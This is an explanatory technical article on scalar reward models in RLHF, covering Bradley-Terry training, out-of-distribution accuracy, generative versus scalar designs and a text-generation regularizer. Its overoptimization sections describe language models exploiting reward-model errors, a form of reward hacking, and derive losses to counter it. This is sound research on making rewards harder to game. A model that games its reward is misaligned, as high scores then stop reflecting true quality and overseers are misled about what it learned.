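# Hidden-state regularization and hybrid designs for more robust scalar reward models

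## What is a scalar reward model, and what goes wrong on unfamiliar text?

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how good a text is as a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it scores the responses that a large language model writes during training, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Developers can also use a reward model once the language model is trained, to pick the best of several drafts when the system answers a user. In both cases the reward model replaces a human judge, because paying people to judge millions of responses would cost too much.

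A scalar reward model returns a single number for each pair of prompt and response. It takes little compute to train and run, but it tends to lose accuracy on text unlike its training data. Since 2023, researchers have tried to fix this by adding training losses that constrain the network's internal representations, by combining several reward models, or by having the model write an assessment before it gives the number.

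### From language model to reward model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a hidden state, a vector that often has a few thousand entries, and an output layer, the language-model head, turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar reward model, engineers keep everything below the output layer (the backbone) and attach a reward head, usually one linear layer that maps a hidden state to a number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, for instance, cut the output layer off small open models and put a scalar head in its place. The prompt and response go in together, and the head acts on the hidden state at the last token, since in a left-to-right network only that position depends on the whole text. If h is the last hidden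 state, the reward is

r = w · h + b

where w and b are the weights of the head. Those weights start out random, and training against a random head can distort the features that the backbone already has. Training normally adjusts the backbone as well as the head.

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt with two responses, of which a person or a stronger model has marked one as better. Write r⁺ for the reward of the chosen response and r⁻ for that of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns the two rewards into a probability that the chosen response wins:

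P = σ(r⁺ − r⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)))

The Bradley-Terry loss is −log P, averaged over the pairs. Suppose the chosen response gets a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one gets 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, P would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. A difference of 4 would reduce the loss to 0.02. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the difference always lowers it further.

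The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change the loss, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and rewards for different prompts need not be comparable. Researchers who plot rewards from several models therefore shift them to a common zero first.

A generative reward model keeps the language-model head and outputs its judgment as text, or as the probability of a verdict token such as "yes". It can generate reasoning about the response before the verdict, which provides a readable explanation. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as usually better on unfamiliar data and more compute-intensive to run.

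### Kinds of unfamiliar text

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, such as pairs held out from the training set. They are out-of-distribution when the prompts, responses or subject matter differ from those in the training data. A reward model can perform well on one of these kinds of difference and fail on another, so it helps to distinguish them.

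The mildest shift is in the prompts, as when a reward model trained on easy mathematics questions is given competition problems, or the same questions in different wording. The responses shift when the prompts stay the same but a different language model writes the answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of two model families: Llama tends to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen tends to write longer answers. RLHF itself causes this shift, since it changes the language model while the reward model stays fixed. The domain can also be new. The survey reports that a reward model for individual reasoning steps, trained on mathematics, carried over to physics and chemistry but did markedly worse on psychology and history.

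The cleanest separate measurement of prompts and responses is from 2023 and concerns a small model. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a public reward model built on DeBERTa, a text encoder much smaller than current language models, and tested it on pairs of English summaries, the sort of text it had trained on. It gave the better summary the higher reward in 72.3% of pairs. The researchers then machine-translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German and left the source texts in English. Accuracy fell to 65.69% on average. Translating only the source texts cost far less, with accuracy at 70.29%. (Liu and colleagues repeat the 65.69% but attribute it to random changes of words. In the original study it belongs to the translation experiment.)

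Some of those 6.6 points may come from translation, which can blur the difference between a good summary and a mediocre one. Translation explains the calibration results less well. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points on translated summaries, so its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues also found that even random prompts did less damage than they had expected, which suggests that the reward depended mostly on the response rather than on whether it fitted the prompt.

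Accuracy can fall further under mixed shifts, where prompts and responses both change. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained scalar reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. A model built on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, and trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of GPT-4 judgments, had an accuracy of 77.5% in-distribution and an average of 65.6% on the other datasets.

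That comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the test sets differ in difficulty. On HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments of chatbot conversations, even the model trained on HH-RLHF reached only 70%. Comparing models on the same test set is fairer, and it still shows a loss. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7%, against 66.2% for a model trained on votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 63.9% for one trained on HH-RLHF. But on the Chatbot Arena pairs, the UltraFeedback model did as well (74.4%) as the model trained on Chatbot Arena (74.1%), which may be because the Arena dataset is much smaller than UltraFeedback. Readers therefore need to know both the training set and the test set to interpret an out-of-distribution score.

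### Overoptimization

A wrong score on a single test pair does little harm, but scoring errors become a problem when an optimization process searches for high scores. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a language model's outputs move steadily away from the reward model's training texts as the language model trains, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Overoptimization is the stage at which increasing the learned reward further makes true quality stall or fall.

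The simplest way to push is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. A larger n means more pressure. Researchers usually express that pressure as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the kept responses has moved from the language model's original distribution. For best-of-n it has a closed form, with natural logarithms:

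KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the language model's own responses that score below it. If ties never occur, u is uniform for an ordinary draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the best-of-n density. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 405, this is 6.00 − 1.00, or about 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each additional nat requires roughly 2.7 times as many samples. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, which is about 8.4 nats.

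Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a great many responses, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a synthetic design that most later work has copied. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as optimization progressed.

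The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which errors eat it up. The peak lies at d = α/2β and has height α²/4β, so a reward model with half the β would allow twice the gain. Under PPO the curve had a similar shape, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

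Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for high noise, but the gold score would still rise. If noise and gold score varied equally, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score. The observed decline therefore requires errors that have a different distribution or depend on the response itself. Systematic errors on unfamiliar responses would fit that description and link overoptimization to out-of-distribution accuracy, though the experiment does not isolate them as the cause.

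A weakness of this design is that the gold model is itself a reward model, and the proxies may share its blind spots. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, while human annotators agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time. Coste and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels.

More training data improves a reward model, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and √M fitted much worse (0.803). If the square-root form held beyond the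 tested range, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only about three quarters as much as the first. Changes to the reward model itself therefore look attractive by comparison.

### The test sets, and what a point of accuracy means

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from a few public test sets. HHH-Alignment contains pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The MT-Bench judgments are human preferences between chatbots' answers to two-turn sets of questions. RewardBench contains pairs from chat, safety and reasoning tasks, some of them deliberately hard. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as out-of-distribution because their prompts and responses differ from those in Unified-Feedback, the large pool of preference pairs used for training.

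Three newer test sets are harder to pass on style alone. In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, on new prompts. RM-Bench pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and presents both in several styles, so a short correct answer may be compared with a long, nicely formatted wrong one. PPE Correctness, part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations suite, uses responses to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following problems with checkable answers, so the labels do not depend on anyone's preferences.

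Accuracy on a set of pairs is the share in which the better response gets the higher reward. Guessing yields 50%, or 25% when there are four candidates. A rise from 70% to 72% removes two errors in every thirty, but how reliable that gain is depends on the size of the set. Yang and colleagues' in-distribution test has 8,000 pairs, so one point is 80 pairs and the sampling error is about half a point. HHH-Alignment has little more than 200 pairs, so one point is about two pairs and the sampling error is about three points. The error is usually somewhat smaller when two models are compared on the same pairs.

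Lin and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as RewardBench do not control what the tested models trained on, so a high leaderboard rank does not prove that a model is robust to new data. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, whereas best-of-n depends on the few top-ranked responses. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the rank correlation between accuracy on pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench and best-of-n results was between −0.4 and 0.4.

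## Does generating text make a reward model generalize better?

Hybrid reward models rest on the premise that generating text, or training to generate it, makes a reward model more robust. Researchers test this by training two models with the same backbone on the same preference pairs, one to output a scalar and the other to output a verdict in text. The generative model usually does better on unfamiliar data. But the two models almost always differ in more than their output, so it is hard to tell which property a scalar model would need in order to generalize as well.

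### Same backbone and data, different output

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained both kinds of model on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The scalar model had a reward head and the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative model read the prompt and both responses together and predicted one token, "A" or "B", without any reasoning before it. Because such models can favour whichever response comes first, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The accuracies, in percent, were:

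| Backbone | Output | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reward head | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Verdict token | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The best-supported result is the gain of about six points on RewardBench, which appears with both backbones on a test of about 3,000 pairs. The gains on HHH-Alignment are weaker evidence because that set is so small. The scalar model's in-distribution lead is also less certain than it looks, because with 1,000 test pairs each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

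Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss gives such a strong training signal that a capable language model overfits, while the longer, more varied input of the generative model makes overfitting harder. Their own algebra shows that the loss function is hardly different, though. If Z_A and Z_B are the raw scores that the language-model head gives the two verdict tokens, and "A" is correct, the generative loss is

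−log σ(Z_A − Z_B)

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with two token scores in place of two rewards. In the scalar model the two numbers come from separate passes, each over one response. In the generative model both come from a single hidden state that depends on both responses. The generative model also keeps its original head, which already fits the backbone.

The researchers also tried label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct verdict at 90% instead of 100%. The loss is then lowest at a difference of about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the difference ever wider. On the 8B backbone, this raised the generative model's RewardBench accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.7% and lowered its HHH-Alignment accuracy from 80.3% to 79.5%.

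*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), an older comparison, found a similar pattern out-of-distribution. It trained several reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, including a scalar model with a reward head, one that predicted only a verdict token, and one that wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning model was trained on its own sampled judgments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training favoured reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one. All three models scored about 73 to 74% in-distribution. On RewardBench, the verdict-only model reached 78.9% and the reasoning model 81.9%, both ahead of the scalar model.

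The differences were larger when Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. The scalar model scored about 94% in-distribution and the reasoning model 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the verdict-only model scored 70.8% and the reasoning model 87.2%. The original Llama model, prompted to reason but given no preference training, scored 76.6% on these pairs, higher than the trained verdict-only model.

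These generative scores are majority votes over 32 samples, which gives the reasoning model an advantage mostly unrelated to how it represents a response. In the UltraFeedback experiment, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the 3.0-point gap between the reasoning model and the verdict-only model.

### Rewards from the probability of the response

A language model can also produce a reward without giving any verdict. An implicit reward model uses the probability of the response itself:

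r = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant. DPO trains a reward of this form. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this implicit reward with a reward head on the same backbone, trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Earlier work, including the cross-dataset tests by Lin and colleagues, had found that implicit reward models tend to be less accurate than reward heads on new data.

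Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. This counts against one proposed explanation, that an implicit model's task is harder because it raises the probability of the responses it rewards and so may have to learn both skills. The reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, and a model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that started with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct answer could then rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still have less than a three-in-a-million chance of writing a correct one.

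One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but thought to be hard to find. An implicit model built on Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, even though it could not generate a single valid route. The reward head picked the valid route in 98.0% of pairs.

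Their own explanation starts from what one training step does to the reward of a response outside the training set. To make the algebra manageable, they hold the hidden states fixed and update only the output layer. A training pair with hidden states h⁺ and h⁻ moves the weights of a reward head in the direction h⁺ − h⁻. The reward of a new response with hidden state h therefore changes by

Δr = η g · h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

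where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. The reward rises if h lies closer in direction to the chosen response than to the rejected one. The exact words matter only through their effect on the hidden state, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state gets a similar change.

When an implicit reward model trains on a response, the change in a new response's reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. The coefficient for each pair is positive if the tokens are the same but can be negative if they differ, especially when either token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Probabilities at each position must sum to one, so making "great" more likely can make "excellent" less likely. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

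In the simplest case, each response is one token, and the Bradley-Terry loss updates only the output weights for the two tokens in each training pair. Weights for tokens that never appeared in training don't change, so any two unseen responses to a prompt keep equal rewards and the accuracy on them is 50%, however informative the hidden states are. A reward head can still rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones in a consistent direction.

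In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used statements that a model could agree or disagree with, and rewarded agreement. The reward-head model and the implicit model both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward-head model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%, meaning it almost always preferred paraphrases of the responses it should have rejected.

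The difference was smaller with ordinary data, and it reversed under one kind of shift. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of six backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. In-distribution, average accuracy was 75.2% for the reward head and 64.6% for the implicit model. On paraphrased and translated responses, it was 66.5% for the reward head and 60.2% for the implicit model. On mathematics and code, the implicit model was more accurate, at 72.0% against 62.1%. The researchers leave the cause of that reversal open. Their explanation covers changes in wording and does not support a general claim that reward heads are more robust.

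Implicit reward models' sensitivity to wording does not extend to every reward that comes from the language-model head. Models that read one response, answer whether it is good, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward resisted changes in wording better than implicit models did. Their output token is the same for every response, so the training step depends mainly on hidden states. Keeping the language-model head is therefore not enough to make a reward robust, because it matters whether the head scores the response's own words or a verdict about them.

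### Why better rankings may not give better rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and a generative reward model can supply one through the probability of its verdict token. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded each response with the probability that a generative model preferred it to a reference response from the same language model. They trained scalar and generative reward models on 40,500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative models ranked pairs much better than the scalar ones on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test for language models that act as judges. Part of the difference may come from extra supervision, because the generative models also trained on the annotators' written explanations.

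Little of the lead survived reinforcement learning. With 3B reward models, the trained language model won 31.4% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons under the generative reward and 30.5% under the scalar reward. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, so a gap of 0.9 points could easily be noise. With 8B reward models the figures were 35.8% and 33.2%, but the scalar reward gave better results on three of the other four benchmarks. (These figures are for language models that reason before they answer.)

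RRC attributes the weak result partly to the verdict probabilities, which often collapse towards 0 or 1 when the reward model reasons before its verdict. A likely reason is that the verdict token depends on the reasoning already written. If the text concludes that response A is better, "A" is almost the only plausible next token. The model's uncertainty appears as variation in its reasoning between attempts. If it favours A in 70% of attempts, each attempt might give A a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, and only the average over many attempts would be close to 0.7.

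When rewards cluster near 0 and 1, they lose information the training algorithm needs. RRC uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and converts each reward into its distance from the group mean, in standard deviations. If five of eight responses get 0.99 and three get 0.01, the five each receive an advantage of 0.77 and the three each receive −1.29, however narrowly they won or lost. If all eight get about 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in the third decimal place.

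Collapse cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the reasoning barely changed the results. The AlpacaEval 2 score went from 31.4% to 32.4% with the 3B reward model and from 35.8% to 35.1% with the 8B one. Without reasoning, the verdicts may also have been worse. Wang and colleagues add that a verdict's probability measures confidence rather than how much better a response is, so a model can be almost certain about a tiny improvement.

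Their remedy is to use only the rankings. One version compares each response with eight fixed reference responses and makes the reward proportional to the number of wins. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 35.8% with the 3B reward model and 39.4% with the 8B one. The generative model's comparisons were useful for training after all, but this version needs eight of them for every response.

### What could produce the advantage

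Three differences between scalar and generative models could explain the results. The generative model may process both responses together, it may do extra computation before it outputs a judgment, and its training may damage the backbone's existing features less.

Seeing both responses makes the task easier, because the model can check where they differ and does not need a scale that covers every possible response. GRAM's generative model saw both responses and its scalar model did not, so the six points on RewardBench cannot all be credited to the output format. Mahan and colleagues included a partial test, PairRM, whose original design reads both responses together but returns scores instead of a verdict token. It matched the other trained models in-distribution but trailed the verdict-only model on RewardBench, which suggests that joint reading alone does not make a model robust. A drawback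 of joint reading is that pairwise verdicts, unlike scalar rewards, can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and RRC needs a separate step to resolve them.

Written reasoning adds computation because each new token requires another pass through the network, and later tokens can use the result. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from the untrained Llama model in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, which scored 60.6% on RewardBench when it gave a verdict directly and 75.2% with reasoning and voting. But reasoning is not necessary for the out-of-distribution advantage, since GRAM's generative model had that advantage without writing any reasoning.

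Whether reasoning helps depends on how the model learns it. Mahan and colleagues also trained a model on explanations from a model that already knew the right verdict. The trained model matched their best reasoning model in-distribution but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. The choice of backbone seems to matter too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that generative training failed with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct but worked with a related model that had already learned to reason. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), reasoning models agreed with a gold model's judgments more often than answer-only models of the same size. However, that test was in-distribution, and the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning while the answer-only models had supervised training. The training method alone made a large difference. One reasoning model scored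 60.0% before training, 60.7% after training on its own successful reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

The remaining possibility is that generating a verdict token avoids the distortion that a randomly initialized reward head can cause in the backbone. The simplest way to limit this distortion in a scalar model is to freeze part of the backbone, which gave mixed results in the GRAM experiments. Freezing raised the scalar model's RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 74.9% with the 8B backbone but lowered it from 72.8% to 70.5% with the 3B backbone.

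Training on text generation looks more promising. The full GRAM method first trains the model to write pairs of responses, with no preference labels, and then trains it on verdicts with label smoothing. It reached 85.1% on RewardBench with the 8B backbone, against 80.7% with label smoothing alone. In a separate test on summaries, Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 labelled pairs, and adding the writing stage raised accuracy from 56.5% to 67.4%, even though they had removed summaries from the writing data. These gains could reflect better features for judging responses as well as less damage to existing ones.

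GRAM still takes both responses as input at once, so its results can't establish whether text generation would help an ordinary scalar model. The Generalizable Reward Model of Yang and colleagues is a more direct test because it is trained with an added text-generation loss but scores one response at a time, without generating text first.

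## How does a text-generation loss regularize a reward model?

Yang and colleagues designed the Generalizable Reward Model so that reward training could adjust the whole backbone without damaging the features it had already learned. The model keeps the language-model head, which engineers normally discard, and during reward training this head continues to predict text from the same hidden states that feed the reward head. The text-generation loss is a regularizer, an extra term that steers training away from some solutions that fit the preference pairs.

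Yang and colleagues justify this design by arguing that training a new head damages the backbone's features. They also derive the text-generation loss from an adversarial setup in which a language model exploits the reward model, but this derivation applies only loosely to the model they trained.

### How a new head distorts pretrained features

The argument about features comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new linear head, while fine-tuning trains everything. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate in-distribution (85.1% vs. 82.9%) but less accurate on ten out-of-distribution test sets (59.3% vs. 66.2%).

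Their explanation is that training alters the features of inputs that resemble the training data, and the head adapts to the altered features. The features of other inputs change less, so the head no longer fits them.

A network with two inputs shows how this happens. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a head multiplies that feature by v. The correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct head is v = 1, but x₂ is always zero in the new task's training data. Linear probing finds v = 1 and gives the right answer everywhere. Fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, which fits every training example. Because x₂ is always zero in training, b₂ stays at 1, and the output for an input with only x₂ is 0.79 times the right answer. If the head starts at v = 3 instead, that output is 2.85 times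 the right answer.

A reward head has the same problem at the start of training. While the head's weights w are still random, the first steps push the hidden state of the chosen response in the direction of w and that of the rejected response in the opposite direction. The problem doesn't require large steps, since Kumar and colleagues prove their result for infinitely small ones, and the result also holds for a head that starts at zero. Stopping early didn't solve the problem either. Even when they picked the stopping point by out-of-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

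Training the head first, with the network frozen, and then training everything did help. This method reached 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution. On one set of animal photographs, it moved the features about twenty times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The proof covers two-layer linear networks, and the effect depends on good pretrained features and a large distribution shift. Fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two test sets that most closely resembled the training data. The direct evidence for the mechanism is modest, since fine-tuning on the animal photographs moved the features of in-distribution images only about 13% further than those of out-of-distribution images.

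The evidence is weaker for reward models. Yang and colleagues trained reward models with frozen and trainable backbones on 8,000 preference pairs. The frozen model scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment and the trainable one 65.1%, but HHH-Alignment is small enough that this gap could be due to chance. On the MT-Bench judgments, they scored 67.6% and 67.7%. With 40,000 pairs, the frozen model scored lower on both sets. Yang and colleagues conclude that freezing helps only when data are scarce, and that a better method would let the backbone learn while limiting the distortion. They did not test the head-first recipe, which might do this with less computation.

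### Two heads on the same hidden states

In the Generalizable Reward Model, the language-model head reads the hidden state at every position, and the reward head reads only the last one. By default the reward head has two linear layers with 1,024 units between them and a step that sets negative values to zero. A simpler variant has a single linear layer. The total loss is

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

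where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_reg is the text-generation loss and α sets the balance. Yang and colleagues use α = 0.01 by default and 0.001 with the single-layer head. Both losses use the same preference pairs, so the method needs no extra data.

Adding a second head to the two-input network shows how this could protect the features. Suppose the second head, u, starts at its correct value of 1, as a language-model head roughly does after pretraining, and training must also keep u's answers correct. If u stays fixed, b₁ has to end at 1, so v also ends at 1 and the new head gives the right answer everywhere. If u trains along with the rest, it can also adapt to distorted features, so the protection is only partial and v ends at about 0.84 instead of 0.79.

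In a real model, the text-generation loss constrains the reward only indirectly. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the language-model head predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous position. The reward head reads the hidden state at the last token, after which there is no token to predict. The loss therefore affects that hidden state only through the weights that all positions share and the earlier hidden states it draws on.

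Most of the experiments also limit changes to the backbone by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Any benefit of the text-generation loss in those experiments is in addition to whatever effect LoRA has.

### Three text-generation losses

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_reg. The first is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

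Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the probability from the language-model head, π_ref is the probability from the original model, and β is 0.1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to an implicit reward, so the backbone learns the same preferences through both heads. Yang and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as implicit reward learning used for regularization. This loss requires the original model's probabilities, so training holds a second model in memory.

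A version without the reference model saves that memory:

L_DPO-noref = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)))

The simplest version uses only the chosen response. Yang and colleagues name it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to reproduce example texts:

L_SFT = −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x))

The ordinary SFT loss is −log π(y⁺|x). The added sigmoid makes almost no difference when the response is improbable, as any response of normal length is. For example, if a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, then log π(y⁺|x) is −200, and multiplying by β gives −20. β times the ordinary SFT loss is therefore 20, and the loss with the sigmoid is log(1 + e²⁰), which is larger by about two billionths. Even for a response with a probability close to 1, the gradient would fall only to half of β times the ordinary gradient, because a log-probability cannot rise above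 zero.

The regularizer is therefore ordinary SFT with a weight of about αβ, or 0.001. In the example it adds 0.2 to the total loss, while the reward loss starts at about 0.69. This fits the tuning results with the ordinary SFT loss, where Yang and colleagues found that α = 0.001 did better overall than 0.005, the only other value they report.

The calculation treats log π(y⁺|x) as the sum over all tokens, as is usual. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether they average over tokens instead. If they average, the example's log-probability is −1 and the gradient is a little over β/2 times that of an averaged SFT loss. The regularizer would still behave like SFT, but with a smaller weight.

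The SFT version trains the language-model head to generate the chosen responses, while the DPO version trains it only to make them more likely relative to the rejected ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the difference with three possible responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a model could give c half the probability even if c is the worst of the three. Adding the SFT term, −log π(a), makes the loss lowest when a has all the probability. In a reward model, DPO regularization can therefore succeed while the language-model head becomes worse at generating the chosen responses, so it gives weaker protection than SFT to the features that generation needs. This may be one reason why Yang and colleagues found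 the SFT version the most stable.

### Deriving the loss from an adversary

The other argument for the method begins with overoptimization. The Bradley-Terry loss does not register an inflated reward for a response that appears in no training pair, but a language model trained on the reward can exploit it. Yang and colleagues therefore start from an objective that penalizes rewards a language model could exploit:

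minimize over r: L_reward(r) + γ · max over π of J(r, π)

J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The adversary is the language model, or policy, π. J is the usual RLHF objective, the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its maximum is the highest value of J that any policy could achieve under this reward model, and γ sets the weight of this maximum. The reward model has to fit the preference data while keeping the maximum low.

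Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) and Liu, Lu and colleagues had already used this kind of objective to train language models directly. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty when they can collect new preference labels during training. An overrated response is then worth trying, because the new labels can correct the error.

The KL penalty makes it possible to write down the best policy exactly:

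π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z(x)

Averaged over responses from π\*, the left side is the maximum of J. The right side is the same for every response to a given prompt, so averaging the left side over any other collection of responses must give the same result. Yang and colleagues choose a collection whose average reward is zero and call its source the calibration policy. The reward then drops out:

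max J = −β E_cal[log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Training does not change π_ref, so that term can go. If the calibration policy produces the chosen responses in the dataset, what remains is −β log π\*(y⁺|x), which is β times the ordinary SFT loss. (Both Yang and colleagues and Cen and colleagues write log Z instead of β log Z in an intermediate step. Liu, Lu and colleagues have the correct value, and the final formula is the same.)

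A small example shows why this loss penalizes exploitable rewards. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to a chosen response A and another response B, with β = 1 and a reward of 0 for A. If B's reward is −2, the best policy π\* gives A a probability of 0.88, and max J is −0.57. If the reward model overrates B at +2, A's probability falls to 0.12 and max J rises to 1.43. With A's reward fixed at 0, raising A's probability under π\* requires lowering B's reward, even if B appears in no training pair.

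Yang and colleagues derive the DPO term by splitting the reward loss into two parts, with weights 1 − α and α, and rewriting the reward in the α part in terms of π\*. The Z terms cancel because both responses have the same prompt, which leaves the DPO loss. Within the derivation, this is still the same quantity as the reward loss, so it adds no constraint. Only the SFT term protects against exploitable rewards, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the SFT version worked better.

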